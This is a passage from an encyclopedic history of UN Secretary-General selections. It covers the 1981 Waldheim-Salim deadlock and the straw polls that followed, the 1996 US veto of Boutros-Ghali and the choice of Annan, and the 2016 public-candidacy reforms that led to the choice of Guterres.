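In September 1981 Waldheim announced he was available for a third five-year term, which no Secretary-General had sought before. His opponent was Salim Ahmed Salim, Tanzania's 39-year-old foreign minister and the official candidate of the Organisation of African Unity. The Non-Aligned Movement had also endorsed him.

China backed Salim because it wanted a Secretary-General from the Third World. Diplomats said the United States was wary of his reputation as a radical. Time's *Waldheim bows out—for now* reported that Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador, argued that a Secretary-General who politicised the UN further would be the "kiss of death". NZPA-Reuter's *U.N. deadlocked in tussle for new head* reported that she publicly refused to confirm that she had vetoed Salim, but said she liked him a lot and was sure he would make a fine Secretary-General if elected.

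The other three permanent members reportedly favoured Waldheim but did not want to offend Salim's supporters with a veto, according to The Press's *Council meets to vote on top U.N. job* (1981). Salim also had some support among Western allies. Australia's prime minister, Malcolm Fraser, backed him in a letter to Margaret Thatcher, filed under *United Nations* in her archive.

The Council held four ballots on the first day, 27 October. Members could vote for both men. The Press' *Waldheim tipped to keep job* (1981) gives the votes in favour:

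| Ballot | Waldheim | Salim | Vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | China against Waldheim, United States against Salim |
| 2 | 11 | 10 | China against Waldheim, United States against Salim |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | China against Waldheim |
| 4 | 10 | 6 | China against Waldheim |

Salim led by one vote on the first ballot, and Waldheim by one on the second. After that Salim fell below the nine votes he needed, so an American vote against him no longer affected the result. He may have lost votes because members saw that the United States would not let him win, but China's vetoes did not drive away Waldheim's supporters in the same way. Some diplomats expected China to make its point and then relent, as it had twice before.

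Two more ballots the next day changed nothing. The Council then suspended the voting, with Waldheim still ahead and diplomats treating Salim as virtually out of the race. By Time's count, Salim reached nine votes in five of the sixteen ballots, and the United States vetoed him each time. Three of those five must have come in the last ten ballots, after the suspension. Security Council Report counts fifteen American vetoes, which may include votes against Salim on ballots where he had fewer than nine votes. Both sources count sixteen Chinese vetoes of Waldheim, who had enough support to win every time.

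Several other people were interested in the job, including Ortiz de Rozas; Prince Sadruddin Aga Khan, a former UN High Commissioner for Refugees; and Javier Pérez de Cuéllar of Peru, a former UN under-secretary-general. The Press' *Deadlock on U.N. job* (1981) reported that they were reluctant to come forward unless Salim withdrew or the Council formally declared an impasse. The Council's president for October, Jaime de Piniés of Spain, refused to declare one. Kirkpatrick called the situation a "deadlock within a deadlock" because neither Waldheim nor Salim would withdraw unilaterally, and no new candidate wanted to come forward until they did.

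### Otunnu's survey

Olara Otunnu of Uganda became president of the Council in December. He later told an interviewer for the Yale oral history project on the United Nations that he had been Uganda's representative on the Council when the selection began. Diplomats believed that Uganda had voted against Waldheim in October, so Otunnu was not a neutral figure. But as an African president of the Council, he was probably better placed than most to ask Africa's candidate to step aside.

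At the start of December, Waldheim wrote to Otunnu asking the Council to leave his name off further ballots. This left Salim as the only candidate, and the United States was ready to veto him again. African delegations initially refused to let Salim stand aside because their heads of state had chosen him, according to a report in Papers Past. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2016) recounts that Otunnu eventually persuaded both men to step aside.

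A British MP asked his government whether it would support a Chinese proposal to break the deadlock by keeping Waldheim for two more years, in return for a Western promise not to veto a Third World candidate afterwards. The government answered on 10 December that the proposal was no longer under consideration because the Council expected to vote soon on a wider range of candidates (Hansard, 1981). The terms suggest that China had little against Waldheim himself and cared mainly about where his successor came from.

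Otunnu drew up a list of nine new candidates and surveyed the Council informally. The five permanent members marked the candidates they would "discourage" on a blue form, and all fifteen members marked those they would "encourage" on a white form. The white forms showed who could reach nine votes, and the blue forms showed who was likely to face a veto. Elected members could object only by not encouraging someone.

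The survey identified Pérez de Cuéllar as generally acceptable. He had stayed at home and not campaigned. Peru had announced in October only that he would be available if the Council could not agree on Waldheim or Salim. This kept him out of the sixteen ballots, in which members had taken positions against Waldheim and Salim that were hard to retract. The Council recommended him in a formal vote on 11 December, and he took office on 1 January 1982.

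Otunnu's method resembled the Indian plan of 1950, under which the permanent members would have struck out the names they could not accept. The United States had campaigned against that plan because it wanted to keep Trygve Lie. In 1981 the Council tried elimination only after both leading candidates had stepped aside, so no government's favourite could be eliminated in the first round.

### What the straw poll changed

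The straw poll let the Council test support for a candidate without risking a formal defeat. Possible candidates did not have to challenge Waldheim or Salim openly, and a permanent member could object and later drop the objection without reversing a recorded vote. The straw poll also saved time. The Council had spent five weeks voting on the same two people, but it settled on someone else about a week after Waldheim withdrew.

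Formal vetoes were still possible. Security Council Report counts one Soviet veto against Sadruddin Aga Khan in 1981. This veto must have come after Waldheim and Salim stepped aside, because they had been the only names on the earlier ballots.

The straw poll also made the selection harder to follow. The formal ballots were already secret. In 1971 the Council's president announced how many permanent members had opposed a candidate only if the candidate had at least nine votes, and diplomats had to work out which members they were. But repeated vetoes were hard to hide. By the end of October 1981, newspapers as far away as New Zealand were reporting that China was blocking Waldheim and the United States was blocking Salim, and journalists could ask Kirkpatrick to explain the American vetoes.

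A permanent member that marked its objection to a candidate on a blue form faced no questions about its reasons. The United Nations' *Selection and Appointment of Javier Pérez de Cuéllar* lists only four nominees for 1981: Waldheim, Salim, Sadruddin Aga Khan and Pérez de Cuéllar. The official account therefore omits most of the nine people on Otunnu's list, along with any objections to them. The reason for a veto can remain in dispute even when everyone knows who cast it, as with the Soviet veto of Jakobson, but after a straw poll outsiders may not know that anyone objected.

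The Council kept using straw polls and adapted them. In 1991 it replaced the two forms with a single colour-coded ballot, and elected members could now register objections too. It added a "no opinion" option in 2006.

### The two-term limit

No Secretary-General since Waldheim has tried for a third term. Many governments now treat two terms as the limit, but no rule requires it. Resolution 11(I) provided for a single renewal, but only for the first Secretary-General. U Thant served about ten years in total under three appointments, although the first only completed Dag Hammarskjöld's unfinished term.

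The two-term limit dates from China's sixteen vetoes, but China cast them because it wanted a Third World Secretary-General, not because it wanted a limit. It reportedly offered to keep Waldheim for two more years, which would have taken him past ten years in office. Later Secretaries-General could still learn from his defeat that a third term is hard to win, since it requires another Security Council recommendation and ten years is ample time to displease at least one permanent member.

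### Pérez de Cuéllar and the "lowest common denominator"

A 2016 Global Observatory article on these selections used the phrase "lowest common denominator" in its title. The complaint is that a system with five vetoes favours a candidate nobody objects to over one many governments strongly want. Rogers had made a similar point in 1971, when he warned against choosing by elimination. The French ambassador had also told the other permanent members that a candidate should have something in his favour as well as a lack of objections.

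The 1981 selection fits the first half of this complaint. Salim and Waldheim each won eleven votes on at least one ballot, but the job went to Pérez de Cuéllar, who had not been on the ballot. His record, however, suggests that he was not weak.

In his first annual report, in 1982, Pérez de Cuéllar warned that the world was close to a new international anarchy and criticised the Security Council's failure to act. In 1984, without waiting for the Council to ask, he sent experts to Iran to investigate reports of chemical attacks during its war with Iraq. They confirmed the use of mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun, which was awkward for the Soviet Union and France because they were selling weapons to Iraq. In 1986 he ruled that France must apologise to New Zealand and pay it seven million dollars for sinking the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior*. Both governments had asked him to settle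 the dispute, and the ruling also helped France by requiring New Zealand to hand over two imprisoned French agents.

He kept the permanent members' support despite all of this. They wanted him to stay in 1986, although he had just had heart surgery and was reluctant to take a second term while the UN was short of money. The Council recommended him unanimously.

His best-known successes came in that second term. He negotiated the ceasefire between Iran and Iraq in 1988, and his mediators brought El Salvador's government and rebels to an agreement in his last hours in office, on 31 December 1991. These successes owed much to the thaw between Washington and Moscow, which made the permanent members willing to work together. He had tried and failed to keep the Falklands war from escalating in 1982, and his trip to Baghdad in January 1991, days before the American-led attack on Iraqi forces, also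 failed. A more forceful Secretary-General might have done no better in either case, since the governments concerned had largely made up their minds.

The complaint fits Waldheim better. American officials expected him to avoid making enemies, and five years later the big powers were content to keep him. No permanent member blocked Pérez de Cuéllar either, but he was a skilled mediator who had worked inside the UN and knew its limits. The 1981 vetoes removed the two candidates with the most support, but the Council still found a capable third.

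## The United States veto of Boutros Boutros-Ghali, 1996

Javier Pérez de Cuéllar retired at the end of 1991, and the Security Council chose Boutros Boutros-Ghali of Egypt to succeed him without a veto. Five years later, the United States vetoed Boutros-Ghali's reappointment, although all fourteen other members voted for it. He is the only Secretary-General denied a second term by a veto.

### An easy selection in 1991

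African governments believed it was their turn to fill the post. The Organisation of African Unity (OAU) put forward six candidates and promised that its members would vote against any non-African candidate in the General Assembly. China was the only permanent member to accept the principle of rotation. American officials wanted a well-known politician who could tame the UN bureaucracy, and many diplomats assumed that President George H. W. Bush favoured Brian Mulroney, Canada's prime minister. Mulroney withdrew after objections from African governments and from his own party. The Los Angeles Times' *Egyptian Official Selected as U.N. Secretary General* reported that Washington never came up with another name.

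Boutros-Ghali, Egypt's deputy prime minister, spoke French, as France insisted, and came from the Third World, as China wanted. Egypt was also an OAU member. Most African governments would probably have preferred Bernard Chidzero of Zimbabwe, but his candidacy was weakest with France. Deen (2026), in *A UN Secretary-General who Defied the US*, retells Boutros-Ghali's story of hearing Chidzero switch to French in mid-conversation. Boutros-Ghali told him that to please France he would also have to speak English with a French accent.

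Boutros-Ghali and Chidzero tied in October 1991 with ten encouragements each. On 21 November Boutros-Ghali won eleven, with nobody against him and four members neutral, while Chidzero fell to seven after France and Belgium won over four of his supporters. The United States had not wanted Boutros-Ghali but did not think he was worth blocking, and it was reportedly one of the four neutral members. Its abstention does not appear in the formal record, because the UN Security Council's *Official Communiqué of the 3017th Meeting of the Security Council* (1991) reports that the members adopted the recommendation unanimously after a secret ballot.

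Boutros-Ghali had tried to reassure the Americans. He told John Bolton, then the State Department official responsible for international organisations, that the UN would be paralysed without American support. He also said that he would serve only one term, and American officials later remembered this.

### Somalia, Bosnia, the dues and Qana

In October 1993 eighteen American soldiers died in a raid in Mogadishu, the Somali capital, where the UN had a peacekeeping force. Officials of the new Clinton administration blamed the UN and its Secretary-General. Meisler (1996), in *Getting Rid of Boutros-Ghali*, pointed out that the soldiers had been under an American general who reported to a US headquarters in Florida. The White House thought it politically unwise to mention this.

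In Bosnia the United States wanted to bomb the Serb forces, and it accused Boutros-Ghali and his envoy, Yasushi Akashi, of obstructing this. Britain and France were the main obstacle, because they supplied most of the peacekeepers and feared reprisals against them. But Boutros-Ghali made himself easy to blame by keeping a say over air strikes. Meisler (1999), in *The Revenge of Boutros Boutros-Ghali*, a review of Boutros-Ghali's memoir, argues that he should have left the decision to the French general in command. The general would probably have decided the same way, and Washington would have had to quarrel with France instead.

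Boutros-Ghali usually gave way to the United States on appointments. When President Clinton wanted an American man to run UNICEF, the UN children's fund, Boutros-Ghali asked for a woman, because Belgium and Finland had already proposed strong women candidates. By Deen's account, Madeleine Albright, the US ambassador to the UN, rolled her eyes at the request. The Americans then put forward Carol Bellamy, who trailed the Finnish candidate by 12 votes to 15 in a straw poll of the fund's board. Boutros-Ghali asked the board's president to persuade the members to support Bellamy, so the post stayed with an American, as it had since the 1940s.

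Boutros-Ghali was less tactful about the money the United States owed the UN. Estimates of the debt by 1996 ranged from $1.4 billion to $1.7 billion. In January he said in London that there was "a certain dishonesty" in withholding money from the UN and then calling it ineffective. Albright replied that he should choose his words carefully. In April he published a New York Times article headlined "The U.S. Must Pay Its Dues". Global Policy Forum, a campaigning group that monitored the UN and took his side, recorded these exchanges in a chronology of the year.

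On 18 April 1996 Israeli artillery shelled a UN post at Qana in southern Lebanon, killing many civilians who had taken shelter there. Israel called the shelling an accident, but a UN military investigation concluded that it probably was not. Boutros-Ghali released the investigation's report on 7 May, which angered both Israel and the United States. Six days later the Americans told him that they would veto his reappointment. The report probably did not cause the veto, though it may have confirmed their opinion of him. Clinton's advisers had been discussing the reappointment since late 1995, and Global Policy Forum believes that they had decided by early April, before the shelling.

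### The private warning and the June leak

Warren Christopher, the US secretary of state, delivered the warning on 13 May at Boutros-Ghali's official residence. Boutros-Ghali asked for the reasons, but Christopher declined to give any, saying he did not want to endanger their friendship. When Boutros-Ghali suggested that Christopher, as a lawyer, might plead his case to the president, Christopher answered that he was the president's lawyer.

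That spring Christopher also offered him one more year in office if he would give up a full second term. According to The New Republic, an American magazine unsympathetic to Boutros-Ghali, he refused so haughtily that the normally placid Christopher lost his temper. Meisler, working from the memoir, instead writes that he said he must first consult the president of Egypt. This was a strange answer, since he had insisted for four years that he took instructions from no government. When an emissary later repeated the offer, Boutros-Ghali replied that he did not take "baksheesh", meaning a tip or a bribe.

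Boutros-Ghali wrote afterwards that he would have accepted two years, but he seems never to have told Washington, so the two sides may have been only a year apart. By the time President Jacques Chirac of France proposed a two-year extension, the Americans had lost patience. A State Department spokesman said at a press briefing that even the one-year offer was "off the table", Reuters reported.

On 19 June someone telephoned the New York Times to say that the United States would veto Boutros-Ghali, and reporters soon identified the caller as Christopher. The newspaper reached Boutros-Ghali in Bonn, and he immediately announced that he would run. The French government, his strongest supporter, had learned of the decision only shortly before the leak. Publicity made the threat much harder to withdraw. Usborne (1996), in *US votes alone to see off Boutros-Ghali*, thought that the administration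 was trapped from June onwards by its fear of looking weak.

American diplomats then urged African governments to find another candidate, and an unnamed official warned that Africa could lose its second term in the post if it stayed loyal to Boutros-Ghali. The threat did not work at first, and the OAU's leaders endorsed him at their summit in Yaoundé in July. Later that month the US mission threatened action against any UN employees who campaigned for him at the organisation's expense, which his spokeswoman compared to McCarthyism. Egypt attached the OAU leaders' declaration to his formal nomination, the United Nations' *Letter dated 12 November 1996 from the Permanent Representative of Egypt* (1996).

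Clinton met Boutros-Ghali for about ten minutes at the UN on 24 September. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by David Johnson* (1996), they discussed Burundi, Angola, Haiti and terrorism, but not the Secretary-General's future. The spokesman added that the decision to replace him was "irrevocable". Boutros-Ghali and his aides thought the threat was a campaign ploy and expected Clinton to drop it after the presidential election on 5 November.

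### Reform, Congress or independence?

The American government's stated reason was that Boutros-Ghali resisted reform. Pressler (1996), a Republican senator, made this case in detail in his speech *New Leadership Is Needed at the United Nations*. Boutros-Ghali claimed to have cut UN staff by 10 per cent, or nearly 1,000 posts. Pressler replied that about 750 of these were vacancies he was leaving unfilled from month to month, and that most of the others were clerical jobs already due to go. Meanwhile, the budget added 125 professional posts, which typically cost 40 per cent more than clerical ones. The UN's new inspectorate could recommend changes but not enforce them. Pressler also said that Richard Thornburgh, a former US attorney general who ran UN management in 1992, submitted a scathing report, and that Boutros-Ghali refused to publish it and tried to have every copy shredded.

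If Pressler's figures were right, the savings were smaller than claimed. Even so, Boutros-Ghali had cut more than his predecessors. The Christian Science Monitor's *Boutros-Ghali blames Clinton for keeping the UN weak* credits him with the UN's first zero-growth budget and calls him in many ways the reformer Washington said it wanted. On the day the Council chose his successor, it passed a resolution, with United States support, commending "the reforms that he has initiated". Farewell resolutions are polite by nature, but this one is hard to reconcile with the claim that he had to go because he would not reform the UN.

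The administration's second argument was that Boutros-Ghali had lost the confidence of Congress, as Albright told the Council in November. One official called him "radioactive" in Washington. Officials said that only a new Secretary-General could persuade the Republican majority to pay the American debt to the UN, the Deseret News reported.

Boutros-Ghali told the Washington Times that month that the United States opposed him because he had been "too independent". Albright's public remarks lend this some support. She said in September that the UN now needed an administrator in charge of reform, and in October that the next Secretary-General should not aspire to be a world leader. Meisler was harsher, writing in 1996 that Washington wanted another Kurt Waldheim, whom reporters had nicknamed "The Headwaiter" for his attentiveness to the powerful.

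The New Republic did not think he was independent at all. In its view, he had tried throughout his term to avoid offending any permanent member, and had got into trouble because they wanted different things. In Bosnia he could not please the Americans without displeasing the French and the British. His record on appointments fits this description better than his speeches do. He seems to have partly agreed. Deen quotes a former UN official's story that Chidzero later asked Boutros-Ghali why the Americans had blocked a man people regarded as their "yes man", and he answered that they had wanted a "Yes, sir" man.

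Clinton was also running for reelection, and his Republican opponent, Bob Dole, had found that mocking Boutros-Ghali's name reliably drew applause. Meisler doubted that this moved more than a few votes, but he thought Clinton's team saw no point in losing even those for a Secretary-General they disliked. The election explains why the administration went public in June, but not why the United States cast the veto two weeks after Clinton had won.

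Opposition in Congress does explain why the United States vetoed Boutros-Ghali even after the November election, because the Republicans had kept their majority and the US debt to the UN was still unpaid. This makes the official argument more credible than he allowed. But Congress disliked him partly because of Somalia, for which the White House had let him take the blame. The administration had therefore helped to create the unpopularity that was a large part of why he lost his job.

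### The Wisnumurti Guidelines

The Council put off the selection until after the American election. Nugroho Wisnumurti, the Indonesian ambassador, became its president in November and gave the members a draft procedure. They adopted it with small changes over lunch on 12 November. Security Council Report describes the procedure as the first attempt to put the Council's unwritten understandings in writing.

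The text, printed as the UN Security Council's *The "Wisnumurti Guidelines" for Selecting a Candidate for Secretary-General* (1996), sets out these steps:

1. Any UN member state may nominate candidates, who need not be its own nationals. Council members may do so informally.
2. The Council president draws up a list and circulates it. Selection can normally begin within 48 hours, and the president may add names later.
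3. The Council holds a straw poll, with red papers for the permanent members. Each paper lists all the names, with one column for "encouraged" and one for "discouraged".
4. The members discuss the result and vote again as often as necessary, with the same names or new ones.
5. Once they agree on a candidate, they formalise the recommendation at a private meeting.

Only ambassadors, each with one or two aides, could attend the discussions. The Secretariat was excluded, which was sensible when its head was a candidate. Under the guidelines, members should seek consensus without undue delay. The guidelines list no qualifications for the job. In this first version, every poll used coloured papers, so signs of a veto appeared from the first round.

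The members also agreed that in 1996 they would first consider Boutros-Ghali alone and, if he failed, consider only other Africans in the next round. The United States accepted the second arrangement to placate African governments, which could then give up Boutros-Ghali without immediately giving up the post.

### Fourteen to one

On 17 November Albright dined with Boutros-Ghali and offered him a foundation in Geneva and the title of "Secretary General Emeritus" if he withdrew. He told her he was not looking for another job. Other diplomats called the offer ludicrous, and nobody could find out who would pay for the foundation. Congress was refusing to pay what the United States already owed the UN.

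The Council held a straw poll on Boutros-Ghali the next day. Thirteen members supported him, the United States opposed him, and Britain abstained because its ambassador had no instructions from London.

The formal vote followed on 19 November, although some accounts date it to the 20th, when the newspapers reported it. Ten members, including China, France, Russia and Germany, sponsored the resolution to reappoint him. The UN Security Council's *Summary Statement by the Secretary-General* (1996) records 14 votes in favour, one against and no abstentions. The vote against was the American veto, which blocked the resolution. The Americans had reportedly asked for a secret ballot, presumably so that other governments could join them without admitting it. None did, and Britain now voted for Boutros-Ghali.

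### How the African governments let go

Boutros-Ghali did not withdraw, and he had some reason to wait. China regarded itself as the champion of the developing countries and might have vetoed any replacement whom African states opposed. His supporters hoped that if the Council then deadlocked, the General Assembly would extend his term, as it had extended Trygve Lie's in 1950. The United States could block him by itself but could not choose his successor alone. It did not name a candidate because, given the mood at the UN, other members would have rejected anyone it proposed.

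African governments had to propose another candidate, but for two weeks they refused. On 25 November, Botswana's ambassador announced that Boutros-Ghali was their only candidate. Italy suggested reappointing him for two years and then choosing another African, and France and Germany supported a two-year extension. Albright told the Council on 29 November that the United States would accept no compromise.

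On the same day, Paul Biya, the president of Cameroon and chairman of the OAU, wrote to African governments that they should add names to the list of candidates. His letter became public on 2 December, and a delighted Albright declared that the logjam had broken. African governments had been defending a second term for Boutros-Ghali and a second term for Africa. The veto meant they could no longer have both, and the American threat to consider candidates from other continents gave them a reason not to wait too long.

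Still, no government wanted to be the first to nominate someone against Boutros-Ghali. On 3 December he asked the Council's new president, Paolo Fulci of Italy, to leave his name off any ballot with new candidates. Fulci announced the next day that Boutros-Ghali had suspended his candidacy. Because he had not withdrawn, he could return if the Council failed to agree on anyone else. Waldheim and Salim Ahmed Salim had stood aside in much the same way in 1981.

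### France against Kofi Annan

By 6 December the Council had four candidates. Ghana had nominated Kofi Annan, who ran the UN's peacekeeping department, and Côte d'Ivoire had nominated its foreign minister, Amara Essy. The other two were Hamid Algabid of Niger and Ahmedou Ould Abdallah of Mauritania. Salim, whom the United States had blocked in 1981, was now acceptable to Washington, but France threatened to veto him, saying he spoke no French, so South Africa did not nominate him. China would have blocked Moustapha Niasse of Senegal, whose government had recognised Taiwan that year.

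The Assembly was to adjourn on 17 December, so the Council had about a week. It held seven straw polls in three days, and the totals leaked each time. Global Policy Forum gives these "encourage" votes:

| Date | Annan | Essy | Algabid | Ould Abdallah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December (two polls) | 12, 10 | 11, 7 | 7, 5 | 7, 3 |
| 11 December (three polls) | 12, 11, 11 | 7, 7, 6 | 4, 2, 2 | 4, 3, 3 |
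| 12 December (two polls) | 13, 14 | 7 | not reported | not reported |

Annan received one red "discouraged" vote in every poll, and observers had no doubt that it came from France. Essy and the other two French-speaking candidates received two each, from the United States and Britain. Security Council Report estimates that permanent members cast more than 30 such votes in all, though none was a formal veto.

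These votes had little to do with the candidates' abilities. Annan spoke fluent French, but he came from a former British colony, had studied in the United States and was known to be Washington's choice. France could also respond to the veto of Boutros-Ghali by blocking Annan. The American and British votes against the others left Annan as the only candidate with a chance of getting the job. Essy had started one vote behind Annan but lost four supporters by the second poll, probably because they saw that two permanent members opposed him.

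By the evening of 12 December even Egypt supported Annan, and France was the only one of the Security Council's fifteen members still opposing him, just as the United States had been alone in opposing Boutros-Ghali three weeks earlier. France gave in the next day. It had much less at stake than the Americans, who had publicly promised at home to remove Boutros-Ghali. French officials wanted influence and could accept it in another form, and a French diplomat, Bernard Miyet, soon took over Annan's old job as head of peacekeeping. Holding out would also have meant blocking the last African candidate with a real chance, and France cared about the post because of its standing in Africa.

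The other candidates withdrew, and the Council adopted resolution 1090 by acclamation on the evening of 13 December, according to its *Official Communiqué of the 3725th (Closed) Meeting of the Security Council* (1996). The Assembly appointed Annan on 17 December for five years. Fulci had a hundred copies of Wisnumurti's guidelines printed for future use. In his foreword, he called the vote of 19 November "inconclusive".

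### What the veto achieved and what it cost

The United States had the Secretary-General it wanted by 1 January 1997, as it had said it would, but not the quick settlement with Congress that was supposed to justify the veto. On the day of the Council's decision, Clinton promised to work on the arrears in his *Statement on the United Nations Security Council's Selection of Kofi Annan* (Clinton, 1996). The Los Angeles Times editorial *When All Is Said, a Debt’s a Debt* had warned that American influence would suffer further if Washington removed Boutros-Ghali and still failed to pay.

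Congress took three years to agree on a plan to pay the American arrears to the UN. In 1999 it authorised $926 million in three instalments, on conditions that included a smaller American share of the UN budget. The General Assembly reduced the share in December 2000, but Congress released the largest instalment only after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Annan's good relations with Washington probably helped, but Congress evidently withheld the money for reasons that had little to do with who was Secretary-General.

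On 8 November the United States lost its seat on the committee that examines the UN's budget, which was the best place to press for the savings it was demanding. Observers mainly blamed its unpaid dues, but thought the campaign against Boutros-Ghali had contributed. France was furious, and no ally had voted with the United States. Meisler thought the result hurt the UN more than it hurt Albright, who became secretary of state, because it confirmed the belief of congressional critics that the United States had no friends at the UN.

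### Did Annan prove compliant?

Washington had reason to expect an easier relationship with Annan, whom one European diplomat had called "Washington's African". In August 1995, while Boutros-Ghali was travelling and out of reach, Annan had told UN officials in Bosnia to temporarily stop blocking NATO air strikes. Richard Holbrooke, the chief American negotiator there, later wrote that in a sense Annan won the job of Secretary-General that day.

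Annan mostly bore this out in his first term. He produced a reform plan within months and cultivated Congress. When NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999 without the Council's authority, he said that force could sometimes be legitimate in the pursuit of peace, but that the Council should have been involved. The main exception came in February 1998, when the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq and Annan flew to Baghdad to negotiate an agreement with Saddam Hussein on weapons inspections. Clinton accepted the agreement without enthusiasm, and Republicans in Congress accused Annan of appeasement. Three years later the new Bush administration still supported his reappointment, and the Council recommended him by acclamation in June 2001, six months before his term ended.

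The real break came in Annan's second term, over the invasion of Iraq. On 10 March 2003, ten days before it began, he said that an attack without the Council's approval would not conform to the Charter. He avoided the word "illegal" until September 2004, when a BBC interviewer pressed him several times and he said that from the Charter's point of view the war "was illegal". The American, British and Australian governments rejected this. At the end of October he wrote to the American, British and Iraqi leaders to warn against an assault on the city of Fallujah. The letter made matters worse because it came out just as Americans were re-electing George W. Bush.

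In December 2004 Norm Coleman, a Republican senator, called on Annan to resign over corruption in the oil-for-food programme, under which the UN had supervised Iraq's oil sales. The allegations had surfaced in January, before Annan's interview about the war, and some were serious: a company that employed his son held one of the contracts. Coleman's call was therefore not simply revenge, but Annan's remarks on the war had left him with few defenders in Washington, and the administration waited more than a week before its ambassador said it was not seeking his resignation. The following month Annan replaced his chief of staff with Mark Malloch Brown, a British official with better American connections. An independent inquiry under Paul Volcker, a former head of the US central bank, found no evidence that Annan had influenced the contract, but severely criticised his management.

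Annan was therefore more accommodating than Boutros-Ghali in manner and on many questions of policy, but not on the one that mattered most to Washington. He made his sharpest statement in 2004, when he no longer needed an American vote. His 1998 trip to Baghdad shows that he could also take risks while he still needed one, although Clinton had reluctantly consented to that trip, and Annan had no such backing in 2004. The Bush administration could make his last two years miserable but could not dismiss him, and he stayed until his term ended on 31 December 2006.

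## Public candidacies and the choice of António Guterres, 2016

In 2016 the General Assembly questioned all the candidates for Secretary-General in public, most of them before the Security Council began voting. When Kofi Annan's second term was ending in 2006, everyone at the UN knew who was running to replace him, but the Assembly as a whole never questioned them. The permanent members kept their vetoes under the 2016 procedure, and participants still disagree about whether it changed the result.

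### Ban Ki-moon in 2006

Governments openly nominated seven people in 2006, six of them Asian. Some candidates spoke to regional groups or to the Forum of Small States, but nobody asked them for a CV or a statement of plans. Ban Ki-moon, South Korea's foreign minister, led all four straw polls between 24 July and 2 October. Shashi Tharoor of India, a senior UN official, came second each time. In the last poll, Ban had fourteen "encourage" votes and no "discourage" votes. Tharoor had ten "encourage" votes, one more than he needed, but the United States cast a "discourage" vote against him on red paper and he withdrew.

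The permanent members had started discussing the choice much earlier than the rest. According to Security Council Report, the American ambassador, John Bolton, was already discussing an early decision with the other four in January. China signalled that it would accept only an Asian. Canada proposed that governments agree on qualifications for the job, and thirteen non-governmental organisations campaigned for an open process. But *A Better Process, a Stronger UN Secretary-General* (Terlingen, 2017) recounts that the United States had settled on Ban before the Assembly seriously discussed any reform, and that Russia and China agreed soon afterwards. Terlingen also cites Bolton's memoir, in which Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice tells him, "I am not sure we want a strong secretary-general."

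### Resolution 69/321

The campaigners concluded that they had to start sooner. In November 2014, two years before Ban's second term was due to end, most of the same organisations launched a new campaign, 1 for 7 Billion. They worked with the Non-Aligned Movement and with the Accountability, Coherence and Transparency (ACT) Group, 25 states from all regions that wanted the Council to work more openly. The Elders, a group of former leaders that Annan chaired, supported them. Many governments were also frustrated that attempts to enlarge the Council had made no progress, and the Charter already gave the Assembly a part in choosing the Secretary-General.

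Croatia and Namibia led the negotiations on General Assembly resolution 69/321 in the summer of 2015. They assured the permanent members that the text would not alter the Charter or the Council's authority. According to Security Council Report's *The UN Secretary-General Selection and Appointment Process* (2017), China, Russia and the United States preferred the existing practice, while Britain and, to a lesser extent, France wanted a timetable and more scrutiny of candidates. The United States eventually accepted some reform and China did not actively resist it, which left Russia isolated. The Non-Aligned Movement, with about two thirds of the Assembly's members, had raised the possibility of a vote, but the Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus on 11 September 2015.

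In its resolution *Revitalization of the work of the General Assembly*, the UN General Assembly asked its own president and the Security Council's to open the selection with a joint letter and to circulate information on the candidates as they came forward. It listed the qualities it wanted, including leadership, management and diplomatic experience, and invited governments to consider nominating women. It also decided to hold "informal dialogues or meetings" with the candidates. Attendance was voluntary, and the Assembly promised not to hold an absence against anyone. A candidate who stayed away would still have had to explain why, and none stayed away.

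### The joint letter of December 2015

The Assembly's new president, Mogens Lykketoft, a former Danish foreign minister, drafted the letter with successive presidents of the Council. All fifteen Council members had to agree to the text. Security Council Report's *Appointment of the Next Secretary-General* (2015) says that until early December Russia, with China's support, wanted to wait until January, when the elected members who would take part in the choice would join the Council. On 3 December the Council put the draft under a "silence procedure", in which a text passes unless someone objects by a deadline. Russia objected, and Britain and Lykketoft had to negotiate again.

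Russia wanted the letter to mention a "tradition" of geographic rotation, which would have helped Eastern Europe's claim to the post. The final text refers only to "the regional diversity in the selection of previous Secretaries-General", although none of them had come from Eastern Europe. Russia had more success on nominations. Other members were open to candidates from outside governments, but the letter invited only member states to present them. The letter set no closing date, and the Council promised only to begin its selection "by the end of July".

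Lykketoft and Samantha Power, the American ambassador and Council president for the month, signed the letter, the UN's first open call for candidates, on 15 December 2015. The two presidents encouraged governments to put forward "women, as well as men" (United Nations, 2015). Lykketoft set up a web page with each candidate's name, CV and "vision statement", a short account of their plans for office. By late February he had received six candidacies, according to a letter he wrote (United Nations, 2016).

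Lykketoft openly sought more influence for the Assembly. According to The Asian Age, he told reporters that the Assembly would have "an increased de facto power" over the choice if most of its members came to support one candidate. The Assembly could not vote until the Council had made its recommendation, but a permanent member would find it more embarrassing to block a candidate whom most governments had publicly praised.

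### The public dialogues

The first nine candidates appeared before the Assembly on 12–14 April 2016, and the other four in June, July and October. Each had two hours to give a ten-minute presentation and take questions from governments and regional groups. Members of the public in over 70 countries sent in more than 1,500 questions, and the Assembly played video recordings of two or three for each candidate to answer. The UN broadcast the sessions live. The American, British and French ambassadors or their deputies asked questions. China associated itself with the questions of a large group of developing countries, and Russia asked none.

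The format had weaknesses. Diplomats read out long prepared questions, often the same ones, which left candidates little time to answer. Candidates who appeared later could roughly predict the questions. In July ten candidates also took part in a televised debate on Al Jazeera, which several found harder. Some governments thought the debate was a good test for someone who would have to speak to the world, while others thought such debates belonged in national elections.

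The Council also met candidates for the first time, in private and for an hour each. Most members told Security Council Report that they learned little beyond what they had already heard in the Assembly. Council members never discussed the candidates' merits together, before or after these meetings. Some thought it too sensitive to reveal their preferences, and New Zealand, an elected member that year, had its own candidate. Members and candidates found their one-to-one meetings franker and more useful. Many candidates visited the capitals of nearly all the Council members, and often returned to those of the permanent five.

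### What the reformers did not get

Reformers in the campaign, the Assembly and the Council itself also made proposals that failed:

| Proposal | Who opposed it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Several names for the Assembly to choose from | Russia, United States | Not in resolution 69/321 |
| A single, longer term | Some member states, including some in the ACT Group | Guterres received the usual five years |
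| A deadline for nominations | China, Russia, United States | Candidates could enter at any time |
| Official publication of straw polls | Russia, in the end apparently alone | Results leaked instead |
| No coloured ballots in straw polls | No agreement; most elected members did not press it | The Council used them once |
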